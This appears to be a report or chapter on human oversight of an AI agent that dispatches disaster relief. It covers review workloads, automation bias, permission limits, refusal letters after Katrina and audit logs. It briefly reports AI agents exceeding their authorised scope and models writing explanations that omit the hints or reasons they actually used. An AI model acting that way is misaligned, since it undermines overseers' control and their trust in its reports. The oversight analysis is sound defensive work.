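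By 1 a.m., the officer supervising the system has dozens of alerts. In *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical clinicians, 15 of 25 participants feared that AI would add to their mental load and disrupt their attention. Nine worried that biased outputs could override a clinician's reading of the situation, especially if the clinician had less experience. These are expectations rather than measured effects, but they are good reasons to limit alerts to matters that need a decision and to avoid leaving a new officer alone at night.

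At 2 a.m., requests from District D fall sharply. A field team reports by radio that the phone network is down, so the drop may not mean that people need less help. The duty officer blocks any cut to the district's share and sends someone to count households.

If the centre loses its internet connection, the agent may keep sending orders to the depots from the supplier's servers while nobody in the centre can see them. Depot managers therefore need a standing instruction to refuse the agent's orders if they haven't heard from the centre for, say, 15 minutes. They can then radio the centre to report which supplies have left.

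| District | Kits due | Kits that left the depot | Kits still to send | Truck-hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 12 |
| B | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| C | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 28 |
| D | 1,500 | 600 | 900 | 18 |
| Total | 7,500 | 3,700 | 3,800 | 68 |

The trucks have used 52 of their 120 hours, so staff can use the remaining 68 to finish the plan by hand. They should work from the gate count because the agent's last saved record could be wrong. If the record shows 900 kits sent to D but includes a truck that never left, staff who rely on it would send only 600 more, and D would end the night with enough kits for 40% of its households instead of 50%.

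When the connection returns, the agent should stay paused. It may hold queued orders that staff have since filled by hand, and releasing them would send those loads twice. Someone has to enter the manual deliveries, cancel the old orders and have the agent only propose orders for a while before it acts on its own again.

Schmitz and colleagues advise designers to expect this kind of gap. Public agencies run partly manual work across old systems, so oversight tools should work without observing the whole process and include a fallback to people. Schmitz and colleagues also recommend designing the screens with the staff who will use them. A duty officer can act on a message like "D has had no delivery for five hours" more easily than on a technical error rate.

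### Three reviewers and 400 proposals

Suppose the agent makes 400 proposals an hour and three people review them. If each review takes two minutes, they can check

3 × 60 ÷ 2 = 90

proposals an hour, and the other 310 wait. After four hours the queue holds 1,240 proposals, almost 14 hours of work. If the reviewers instead check all 400, they have

3 × 3,600 ÷ 400 = 27 seconds

for each one, with no breaks. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues described earlier, people who had 25 seconds still accepted a third of the wrong AI predictions. Dispatch decisions may be easier or harder than that task, so the authority should measure its own staff.

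There are four ways to make the work fit the people.

| Change | Result | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow the agent to 90 proposals an hour | Two minutes for each | An hour's proposals take almost four and a half hours |
| Add reviewers | Two minutes for each with 14 people | Trained staff, whom other parts of the response also need |
| Review by risk | Two minutes for the proposals that could do most harm | Errors among the rest mostly get through |
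| Narrow what the agent may do | Fewer proposals | Staff do the remaining work, or nobody does |

Slowing the agent does little harm if many of its proposals replace earlier ones. An agent that recalculates every route each minute may produce 400 proposals when 90 would do. But if the proposals are all different deliveries, slowing the agent leaves loaded trucks waiting.

Going from three reviewers to 14 in the middle of a flood is rarely possible. It also helps less than expected if all 14 rely on the same wrong map.

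How many errors risk-based review stops depends on how well the proposals are sorted. If 2% of the 400 proposals are wrong, there are eight errors an hour. Reviewers who check a random 90 for two minutes each and catch half the errors they see will stop about 0.9 errors on average. If they check all 400 for 27 seconds each and their catch rate drops to 20%, they will stop 1.6. Suppose instead that a rule picks out the 60 proposals with the most serious possible effects, and these include five of the eight errors. Reviewing them for two minutes each takes 120 of the 180 available minutes, and the reviewers spend the rest on a random 30 of the other 340. They will stop about 2.6 errors. If the 60 include only one error, they will stop about 0.8, which is fewer than with random checks, though the errors they stop may be the most harmful ones.

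*Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight of AI in public services depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Its experiment used one model on one labelling task and did not test how well reviewers performed.

The agent shouldn't decide which of its own proposals a person reviews. A fixed rule can send a person any proposal that cuts a district's share, exceeds a set number of kits or relies on old data. Domfeh and Dancy describe a related policy from Rastogi and colleagues, which gives people more time when the AI's confidence is low. Combined with explanations, it made people less likely to stick to the AI's first answer and improved the joint accuracy of the people and the AI. The policy would help less when a damage map is outdated, because the agent can be confident and wrong.

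Narrowing the agent's permissions reduces the number of reviews and what can go wrong. If 260 of the 400 proposals are small transfers that keep depot stocks level, the duty officer can switch that function off until morning. The three reviewers then have 77 seconds for each of the remaining 140 proposals, and five reviewers would have more than two minutes. An authority should usually narrow permissions first, then sort the remaining proposals by risk, and slow the agent whenever the queue grows faster than staff can clear it.

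### Green's critique of human oversight

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that reviewers catch a fair share of the errors if they have enough time. Many laws rest on it too. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

The best-known criticism of this assumption is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

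Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

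Green also argues that the policies do harm even when everyone follows them, because they make a poor system look safe enough to adopt and turn front-line staff into a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the leaders who chose it. If officials distrust a system so much that they expect staff to override it often, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

He argues, in part, that an agency usually adopts software because it outperforms its staff, then asks the same staff to find the software's errors, which is harder than their original job. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from disaster work. It tested a system that judged social media posts, satellite images and drone images in five steps, such as deciding whether a post was relevant and how severe the damage was. The system's accuracy was 38.93%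 higher than that of a group of victims, volunteers and other stakeholders with disaster experience. But these people worked without the system's advice, so the study did not test human review. The study also counted an answer as correct if it matched the labels in image and text collections that the researchers had used to train parts of the system.

Green's argument is weaker when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, such as a report that a pumping station has failed. Most of the evidence Green discusses also concerns predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The person checking such a prediction may have little to add and may never find out whether she was right.

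Green would still allow people a role in decisions, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that the proposed form of staff oversight works. The agency would publish both in a report and need approval through a process open to the public. For a relief agent, the staff exercise with planted errors would supply some of that evidence. If an authority can't show that its officers catch errors, it shouldn't count their presence as a safeguard.

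### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias can make an officer miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that this bias is hard to counter because technical, psychological, social and normative factors interact. People can also show selective adherence, accepting advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned.

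In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands follow algorithms more than human experts, and whether they follow advice more when it matches a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

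The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, partly through a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, and if so, that alertness may fade.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. Explanations made no difference to their trust. A duty officer with the same habit would reject a bad plan if she already suspected that the eastern town was worse hit, but accept it if she believed the opposite. Giving one reviewer the field reports before she sees the agent's plan would help. Green similarly considers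 it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. A relief officer could do this once an hour by writing down which district she thinks is worst off.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either human or AI-generated. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed AI had given it. Marking is very different from dispatching water, but a wrongly refused grant is also a harsh error, and caseworkers who review refusals might be less likely to correct it if they believe AI made the decision.

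The design of the screen can also affect whether staff correct the AI's errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Kern and Kreuter describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If approving a truck takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the software makes approval more likely. Rejection should be just as quick, and staff can add the reason after the truck has stopped.

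People sometimes correct a system's mistakes even when doing so takes extra effort. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where a technical fault had made the screening tool show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. The study is stronger evidence for relief work than most experiments, because public employees were making real decisions and had information besides the score.

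AI can also make caseworkers more accurate overall. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot for caseworkers handling complex benefit programmes, followed by a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Caseworkers' accuracy rose by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases, although use of the chatbot tended to decline. The caseworkers used AI as an adviser, which is easier than watching an agent that is already acting.

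We can't assume that human review works or that it fails. It seems to work best when reviewers have independent information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which time pressure increased over-reliance and social accountability reduced automation bias. Direct evidence about agents is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise agents, notes that most work on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. An authority should also repeat its exercises, because performance in one may not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

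### Limits that work when nobody is watching

Limits that must hold even if the duty officer is asleep should be built into the payment, warehouse and login systems, not only in the agent's instructions, because a language model can misread an instruction. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope on several occasions, including in OpenAI's own tests, as the company acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

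**Spending caps.** Suppose the agent can book trucks without approval for up to $2,000 an order. As with depot transfers, it also needs caps on total spending, such as $20,000 an hour and $100,000 a day. If nobody noticed a fault for three hours, the agent could spend at most $60,000. Supplies need similar caps for each district, because an agent can stay within its budget and still empty District C's depot.

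The agent should be able to read only the data it needs and change only the records its task requires. Read-only access to the shared register, for example, would have kept the agent from misdirecting the charity's volunteers in the two-town flood. The agent also shouldn't have a login that lets it raise its own caps or create new accounts.

The agent's authority to act can end with each shift unless the next officer renews it. If that officer doesn't arrive, the agent goes back to only making proposals. Someone still has to decide what happens to trucks already on the road.

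**Automatic pause.** Software can pause decisions about a district when its data are missing or too old, for example when D hasn't reported for two hours. If the agent stops sending supplies to D but carries on elsewhere, it may use up the trucks that D will need. The pause should therefore hold D's undelivered share in reserve, which before the first delivery would be 1,500 kits and 30 truck-hours. It should also trigger a call to the duty officer, so that the reserve doesn't sit in the warehouse all night. She could send a first load based on the number of homes D had before the flood.

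Any of these limits can block a good decision. A $100,000 cap that suits a minor flood may stop deliveries on the second day of a major one. The incident commander should be able to raise the cap for a fixed number of hours, giving a reason, after which the old cap should return automatically. An automatic pause that goes off ten times a night will tempt staff to disable it, so the authority should tune it during exercises. Limits also don't detect unfairness within the permitted range, so an agent may give D slightly too little every day without ever reaching one.

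### Signs that supervision has become a formality

A shift supervisor can look for patterns that suggest nobody is really checking. Each pattern may have an innocent explanation, so she should investigate before blaming anyone.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | They accept whatever the agent proposes | The agent made few mistakes that night | Have a second officer check a random sample of approvals |
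| Most reviews take a few seconds | Nobody reads the proposals | The reviewer had already checked the map that they all rely on | See whether she opened the map and compared it with field reports |
| Approvals come in bursts | Staff clear the queue before a break | Related proposals arrived together | Compare the approval times with the arrival times |
| Nobody has used the stop control for months | Staff don't know how, or fear criticism | Nothing needed stopping | Use it in an unannounced drill and ask staff about it |
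| Rejections mostly concern one group or district | Reviewers follow advice selectively | The agent has a fault that affects that group or district | Check the rejected proposals against field reports |

A high approval rate is the hardest sign to interpret. If 2% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, they should reject about four in 400, so working supervision would produce an approval rate of 99%. No rejections would be more suspicious. If each proposal had an independent 1% chance of rejection, the probability of none in 400 would be 0.99^400, or about 2%. In practice, one bad map can cause many errors at once, so 400 proposals in a row without a rejection are more common than this calculation suggests.

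Some of the guidance Green reviewed warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as solely automated. An authority shouldn't respond by setting a quota for rejections. Officers who have to reject 5% of proposals will reject some that would have sent trucks to the right place. Planting errors among the proposals is a better way to test whether officers are checking them, provided the warehouse system blocks those errors from becoming real orders.

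If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, waiting for their approval delays aid without making it much safer. The agency head should then withdraw the agent's permission for that kind of action and have staff do the work until reviewers catch enough errors in a new exercise.

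## Give reasons and correct errors for affected people

Even careful staff will miss some of the agent's errors, and the people harmed are often the first to notice. A woman whose kitchen is flooded knows that a damage map showing her street as dry is wrong. She can help correct the map only if the authority tells her that it relied on it.

### Two letters about the same refusal

A refusal should tell the applicant what the authority decided, which facts and rule it used, and what the software did. It should also explain how to correct a wrong fact and who can change the result. The two invented letters below refuse the same grant. The first is useless:

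> Status: INELIGIBLE (R-17 LOC/DMG). Our AI system assessed your claim using satellite images and over 200 data points. It is 94% accurate. If you disagree, you may appeal. Please attach supporting documents.

The second is adequate:

> We have refused your application for a $1,000 flood grant. Under rule 4, we can pay only if water rose above the floor of your home. Our software compared your address, 14 Mill Lane, with a damage map based on images from 9 a.m. on 6 May. The map shows no water there. Caseworker Joan Reid checked the map and made the decision. She did not visit your home. If water did reach your floor, you have until 20 June to tell us by phone, by replying to this letter or at the desk in Mill Square library. You can send a photo or ask for an inspection. Another officer, Daniel Osei, will decide within five working days and can approve the grant. You can keep your hotel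 room until then. If he refuses, you can appeal to the county tribunal for free.

The first letter tells the applicant that the authority used AI, but not what the authority believes about her house. R-17 could mean that she lives outside the flood zone or that the damage was too slight, so she may send proof of address when she needs to send a photo of the water line. The accuracy figure doesn't tell her whether her claim is one of the errors. She can see from the second letter that the images were taken before the afternoon when the river peaked. In the Australian bushfire case, a letter naming the place the authority had looked up could have revealed the missing town just as quickly.

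The reasons given to affected people must come from the data used to make the decision, not from a language model's later account of it. The decision letter also shouldn't name a caseworker who only clicked "approve". Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people significantly harmed by a decision based on a listed high-risk system have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

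### Coded letters after Hurricane Katrina

An American court case shows what happens when an agency uses codes to explain why it refused people aid. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, FEMA paid evacuees' rent under a short-term programme, Section 403 of the Stafford Act. In February 2006 it began moving them to a programme under Section 408, which offered up to 18 months of housing aid. Evacuees had to apply and meet its conditions, and those FEMA found ineligible also lost the short-term aid.

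In *Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now v. Federal Emergency Management Agency*, Judge Leon (2006) describes form letters from a computer program that supposedly decided applications automatically. One applicant, Mr Douglas, received the result "INO-Ineligible-Other" in March and learned by letter in May that his appeal had changed nothing. Two more letters, in June and August, listed him as eligible but gave his grant as $0. FEMA's guide to the codes referred people in the "Other" category back to the reason on their letter, and helpline staff gave callers conflicting explanations.

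FEMA extended the short-term programme several times. When Houston asked for another extension for thousands of ineligible evacuees, FEMA granted it for only 113 households. On 31 August, the day the aid was due to end, four evacuees and ACORN, a membership organisation of low- and moderate-income families, asked the court to intervene. Leon declined that day to block the cut-off, and FEMA ended the aid despite his warning that he might later order back payments.

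The US Constitution bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law. Government benefits can count as property if a person has a legitimate claim to them and not just a hope of receiving them. Leon found such a claim because FEMA admitted that it had no discretion over who was eligible. He then weighed three factors from an earlier Supreme Court case:

- **The evacuees' interest.** They could lose their homes while they waited for an appeal.
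- **The risk of error.** People couldn't answer reasons they didn't know, and FEMA admitted that it had wrongly refused thousands of applicants and reinstated them weeks later.
- **The government's burden.** FEMA claimed that better letters would "immeasurably slow" its work. Leon pointed out that it had a file on each applicant and a computer system in which staff could readily add details to the letters.

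FEMA also argued that its appeals process made up for the vague letters. Leon rejected this because an applicant who doesn't know the reason for FEMA's decision has to guess what to prove.

On 29 November 2006, the judge ordered FEMA to explain each refusal, including its factual and legal basis, and to tell evacuees how to fix the problem or appeal. FEMA also had to restore evacuees' short-term aid until they had received the explanation and had time to appeal, and to pay them the aid for September to November. FEMA's press secretary told the *Los Angeles Times* that the law limited how long sheltering aid could last and that some households did not qualify for more (*Judge tells FEMA to restore aid*).

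### The computer system that could not explain

In December, a government lawyer told Leon that FEMA's computer system could not generate the explanations, according to JURIST's *Judge slams FEMA handling of Katrina housing payments as 'legal disaster'*. Leon replied that staff could write the letters by hand. FEMA was relying on software that could refuse thousands of families without giving reasons. An authority can avoid this by requiring sample refusal letters from the supplier before buying a system, and rejecting the system if an outsider can't tell from a letter what to correct.

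Restoring the aid was also difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Housing Assistance* (2007) reports that FEMA called it "an extraordinarily difficult, if not impossible, task" because the agency had provided the apartments through state and local governments.

On 22 December, the D.C. Circuit in *ACORN v. FEMA* (2006) suspended the parts of Leon's ruling that restored aid and required back payments. The appeals court reasoned that the benefits had already ended by 31 August or lapsed when Leon declined to intervene that day. It left the duty to explain in force.

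Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the evacuees, reports in *ACORN v. FEMA* that Leon held 12 hearings in seven weeks to check compliance. FEMA estimated that his order covered about 5,000 households. At least 1,063 of them, roughly one in five, obtained housing aid that FEMA had wrongly denied. A press release from Public Citizen (2007) puts the number at 1,069 and the additional benefits at about $6 million. The evacuees' lawyers dropped the case on 30 January 2007, when everyone they could reasonably locate had received a better notice and a chance to appeal.

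The one-in-five figure is strong evidence that many of the original refusals were wrong and that the appeals process had failed to correct them. It is not an error rate for the whole programme, because some wrongly refused households may never have appealed and FEMA decided these appeals under unusual pressure from a judge.

### The precedent is weak

Leon's ruling was a trial judge's preliminary decision, which other courts don't have to follow. The appeal court doubted that evacuees had a property right in Section 408 aid if they had neither received it nor shown that they were eligible. It later dismissed FEMA's appeal and vacated the injunction, according to *Ridgely v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* (2007), a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

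The Louisiana court nevertheless granted a similar injunction to evacuees who had already received Section 408 aid and wanted it to continue. It criticized the "incomprehensible hieroglyphic abbreviations" in FEMA's letters. On appeal, King (2008), in *Ridgely v. Federal Emergency Management Agency*, vacated the parts FEMA had challenged. Under the Stafford Act, the President "may" provide rental aid, so meeting the conditions does not by itself create a right to it.

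King left open whether FEMA's own practice had created a right. In an earlier case, an official had testified that the initial eligibility decision was essentially automated and that FEMA could not refuse people who met the criteria. An authority that programs software to pay every eligible applicant might therefore give applicants a stronger legal claim than the statute does. However, in a 2010 case the same court, the Fifth Circuit, treated FEMA housing aid as discretionary.

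King also urged FEMA to give applicants understandable reasons whatever the outcome of the case, although one of the three judges did not join that part of the opinion. *ACORN* therefore does not settle whether disaster survivors have a constitutional right to reasons. A legislature or relief authority can remove the doubt by requiring reasons in the programme's rules.

### When a district objects to its share

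The evacuees at least received a letter they could challenge, but the residents of District C did not. The equal-shares plan gives the district 1,000 water kits for 2,000 households. No resident applied for a kit or was refused one, so a tribunal that hears appeals against individual decisions has nothing to review.

Group lawsuits don't easily fill this gap. Leon let ACORN sue on its members' behalf because members had received FEMA's letters, housing was relevant to the group's work, and the court could judge the letters without examining each person's eligibility. District C's complaint would instead be about the allocation rule, the household count or the estimated travel time.

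After Katrina, fair-housing groups challenged the formula that Louisiana's Road Home programme used for some rebuilding grants. The formula was based on a house's value before the storm, and the groups argued that this gave Black homeowners less. The D.C. Circuit's *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD* (2011) vacated an injunction that the court had issued six months earlier, and the parties later settled. The ruling came more than five years after the storm, which is too long for a district that needs water to wait.

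The authority should therefore set up a separate way for districts to challenge their household counts. With every plan, it can publish each district's share, the household count used to set it and the time of the next dispatch decision. A mayor, a charity or a group of residents can then challenge the count by phone, and a named officer has to answer before the next dispatch decision. If District D's officials see that the plan counts only 1,000 of their 3,000 households, they can report the mistake the same night.

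The incident commander can correct a count or a travel time, but objections to the equal-shares rule itself should go to the minister who chose it. Any kit added to one district's share may come from another's, so the authority should publish its answers to objections and check new counts before acting on them. Otherwise, the allocation will favor districts whose mayors are most persistent.

### Aid during a review

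A correction helps little if it arrives after a family has lost its home. The authority can reduce this harm by continuing aid during the review, but it will then pay some people who turn out not to qualify.

Suppose rent aid costs $750 a month, about the average that Public Citizen reported, and one refusal in five is wrong. If reviews take two months, supporting five refused families during the review costs $7,500, of which $6,000 goes to the four who don't qualify. If reviews take half a month, the total is $1,875 and the four receive $1,500. Faster reviews make interim aid much cheaper. The authority should also say in advance whether it will ask for the money back, because a family that fears a debt may refuse help it needs.

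American courts might not order interim payments. King doubted that the payments in the Louisiana injunction could survive scrutiny, because courts are generally reluctant to order benefits for people who haven't shown they are eligible. The programme's own rules should therefore provide for interim aid. For urgent needs, the authority can provide it in kind, for example by letting a family keep its shelter place or delivering water while an officer checks the claim.

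### Phone lines, desks and visits

Survivors also need to reach someone who can change the decision. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how FEMA served survivors of four recent disasters. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, a report from April 2026, gives these figures for FEMA's helpline:

| Disaster | Highest daily share of calls unanswered | Average wait |
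| --- | --- | --- |
| Hurricanes Helene and Milton, two weeks after Milton | 77% | Peaked at 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Texas floods, 6–10 July 2025 | 84% | Peaked at about an hour |

By contrast, FEMA answered 99% of calls between the start of the Los Angeles wildfires in January 2025 and the end of that month. Before the Texas floods, it had cut its surge support by about half because call numbers had returned to normal. FEMA says it gives priority to callers registering for the first time. This makes sense early on, but people who want to challenge a refusal may wait longer as a result.

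About 70% of applicants use FEMA's website. Since June 2025, they have been able to track their applications there and see which documents FEMA needs. More than 239,000 survivors had used the tracker by January 2026. FEMA is in the early stages of developing a virtual assistant to reduce calls. These tools are less useful to people who have no internet connection or whose problem doesn't fit the available options.

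In June 2025, FEMA stopped sending teams door to door, noting that they had produced less than 2% of registrations in past disasters. GAO found a similar share for the four recent disasters, about 52,000 of 2.9 million applications. But officials in one state told GAO that the visits help people who can't reach a recovery centre, including older and disabled people and those without phones or internet. Some of those 52,000 people might never have applied otherwise, so the percentage is a poor measure of what the visits achieved.

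GAO also found that FEMA's letters still confused people. FEMA had revised them in 2022 after testing them with survivors, then changed them again in 2024. Letters asking survivors of Helene and Milton for insurance documents opened with "assistance not approved", followed by "not currently approved" and then "no decision". Some survivors thought FEMA had refused them. Versions from January 2025 explain at the start what FEMA needs. An authority should test every new version with people who haven't seen the letter before, because a revision can bring back a problem that an earlier one fixed.

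### Correct every similar case

One successful appeal may reveal an error that affected hundreds of people. Suppose an outdated map caused 600 wrong refusals and 30% of those households appeal. If each appeal takes half an hour, staff will spend 90 hours correcting 180 cases, and 420 households will still be without relief. People who are ill, busy finding somewhere to live or not fluent in the language are probably less likely to appeal.

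Staff should find every refusal that relied on the old map and check those addresses against a newer one. The authority can pay the clear cases without waiting for appeals and have a caseworker examine the rest. Checking every affected case would also have helped in Robodebt, where the government lost individual cases but kept using the same method.

Corrections to a whole group's cases should be automatic only when they help the people affected. If the new map suggests that some households received grants by mistake, the authority should notify each household individually and give it a chance to respond before demanding money back.

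Some harm will remain after the authority corrects an error. A late grant should cover the costs that the delay caused, such as hotel bills. The authority could also publish a fixed rate of compensation for each day that a family wrongly went without shelter or water. Fixed payments are quick because nobody has to prove an exact loss, but they undercompensate the worst-affected families, who should be able to claim more. The long wait for individually assessed Robodebt claims is a good reason to offer the fixed sum first.

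### Humanitarian standards on complaints

Aid organisations have developed their own rules for how they treat people who have no legal right to a particular kit or tent. The best known is the Core Humanitarian Standard, which organisations adopt voluntarily. Its 2024 edition contains nine commitments to people in crisis, including that they should be able to take part in decisions that affect them, report concerns and complaints safely and get them addressed, and receive support that improves in response to feedback.

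For a relief agent, this means asking residents before the flood season which channels they would trust and explaining who should receive what. During the flood, District C could complain about its share even though no court would hear the case. Complaints about abuse, such as an aid worker demanding sex for food, should go confidentially to trained staff, and neither the agent nor the local team they concern should be able to read them.

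The standard gives people no way to force a change, and organisations fall short of it in practice. The CHS Alliance, one of the standard's custodians, has repeatedly found that organisations score lowest on the complaints commitment.

There is much less evidence on whether complaints change who gets aid. Organisations often count the complaints they receive and close, but "closed" may only mean that someone sent a reply. An authority should publish how many complaints changed a decision, how long that took and how many similar cases staff corrected. *ACORN* is useful partly because it provides such a result, but the result came from a court order, and an ordinary complaints desk might achieve far less.

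### When AI agents file the claims

Applicants can also use AI, for example by asking a chatbot to explain a refusal and draft an appeal. This could help people who struggle with official forms, but staff might also receive more and longer appeals than they can read.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies this problem. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. Its definition of "agent" is broad enough to include ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

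Researchers examined 2,288 candidate services and kept 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or a reputable outside source had linked a surge to AI. Officials made the link in 58 of them. In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write text and handled the rest themselves. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and half the cases showed both changes. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, some people used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits.

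The study can't show that AI caused the surges or how common they are. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release, and officials may blame AI for a rise with several causes. The sample could also miss many cases, because AI-written answers on a short form look like anyone else's. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate. None of their ten illustrative cases involves disaster relief, but they expect the greatest near-term risk in services where a successful claim is valuable and complicated applications have kept demand down. Household relief grants often fit that description.

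Governments can reduce demand quickly by adding fees, in-person appointments or limits on how often people apply. They had added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues warn that these obstacles disproportionately deter poorer, less digitally skilled and otherwise vulnerable people. The measures may also fail against organised abuse. After a flood, a $20 appeal fee would deter a family that has lost everything more than a company that files claims for a share of the payout. Charging for a welfare application is also illegal in many places.

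Increasing capacity avoids that trade-off but takes longer. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check now which services are most exposed, add digital identity checks to them and clarify which measures the law allows. Identity checks let an authority limit repeat claims without charging anyone. They could also shut out people who have lost their documents in a flood, so staff need another way to confirm identity, such as having a known caseworker or neighbour vouch for the person. A limit of one claim per address would be too crude, because FEMA accepts separate applications from housemates and from families separated by a disaster.

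A relief authority can keep its appeal form short by asking which fact is wrong and what evidence shows this. It can take appeals by phone or in person from anyone who can't use the form. Software can group appeals that mention the same map or street, but a person still decides any refusal. If 180 appeals name the same map, staff should check the map before treating the surge as abuse.

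## Keep records and audit the allocation

When 180 families dispute a damage map, staff can check it only if the authority has kept a copy. New images may replace the map within hours, and the supplier may update the agent's model the same week. The authority therefore needs an audit trail, a record that lets an outsider reconstruct what the agent did, what data it used and who authorized it.

### The record of one dispatch

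Suppose District D reports 1,000 households in need instead of 3,000, so the equal-shares plan gives it 600 of the 7,800 water kits. At 2:40 a.m. a truck leaves with 200 of them. The record of that dispatch might look like this.

| Entry | Content | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data received | D's count of 1,000, sent at 10:50 p.m.; no phone signal in D since 9:30 p.m. | Whether the agent had signs that the count was wrong |
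| Rule and versions | Equal shares as signed by the minister on 2 March; the model version, instructions and settings | Whether the agent applied the published rule |
| Tools used | Each request to the stock register, route planner and truck-booking system, with the reply | Where an error entered |
| Alternatives considered | The three plans that the planning program calculated, with their scores | Whether a better plan was available |
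| Permissions | Loads of up to 200 kits without approval, under a named officer's powers | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |
| Human interventions | The duty officer approved the plan after 35 seconds without opening the map | Whether anyone really reviewed it |
| Delivery | 200 kits at the depot gate, 188 handed out, 12 damaged | Whether the kits reached people |
| Later correction | A field team counted 3,000 households at 9 a.m.; the incident commander sent 900 more kits | How long the error lasted |

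The agent's instructions were to treat a low count from a district without phone signal as missing data. The first row matters most here because it lets an auditor see that the agent had both facts and used the count anyway. Without that row, the dispatch looks correct, because 600 kits are 60% of what 1,000 households need.

The audit trail should contain copies of the data the agent used, since a link to "the current damage map" will lead to a different map next week. It should also include every plan the agent made, even for districts that received nothing, because a decision not to send a truck leaves no dispatch record. Depot staff and drivers, rather than the agent, should record deliveries so that an auditor can check independently whether a truck left.

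Some of the evidence will belong to other organisations. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, notes that an agent may combine a model, planning software and tools from several companies. It adds that an overseer may see only the final output when the important event happened in an earlier tool call. Another company may control the log of that call. This is expert opinion rather than test evidence, but it supports applying the contract's terms on logs to every supplier in the chain.

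The authority also has to show that nobody edited the log afterwards. It can do this with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash 2 = H(entry 2 + hash 1)

If someone changes a log entry after it is recorded, its hash and all the later ones stop matching. The authority could still hide the change by recalculating the whole chain, so it should send the latest hash to the audit office every hour. This method can't detect an entry that was false from the start, or an event that nobody logged.

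### An agent's explanation of itself

If an official asks why D got only 600 kits, the agent can give a clear answer within seconds, but a language model writes that answer after the decision and may give a sensible reason that had no effect on the plan. Jenkins and colleagues argue that explanations help with oversight only if they match what the system did, and warn that an agent's confident account can encourage automation bias.

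In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic put hints to the answers into test questions and checked whether models mentioned the hints they used in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of the cases where it used a hint, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are well over a year old, and a test question is much simpler than a relief operation. Newer agents may do better, but an authority shouldn't assume so without testing its own.

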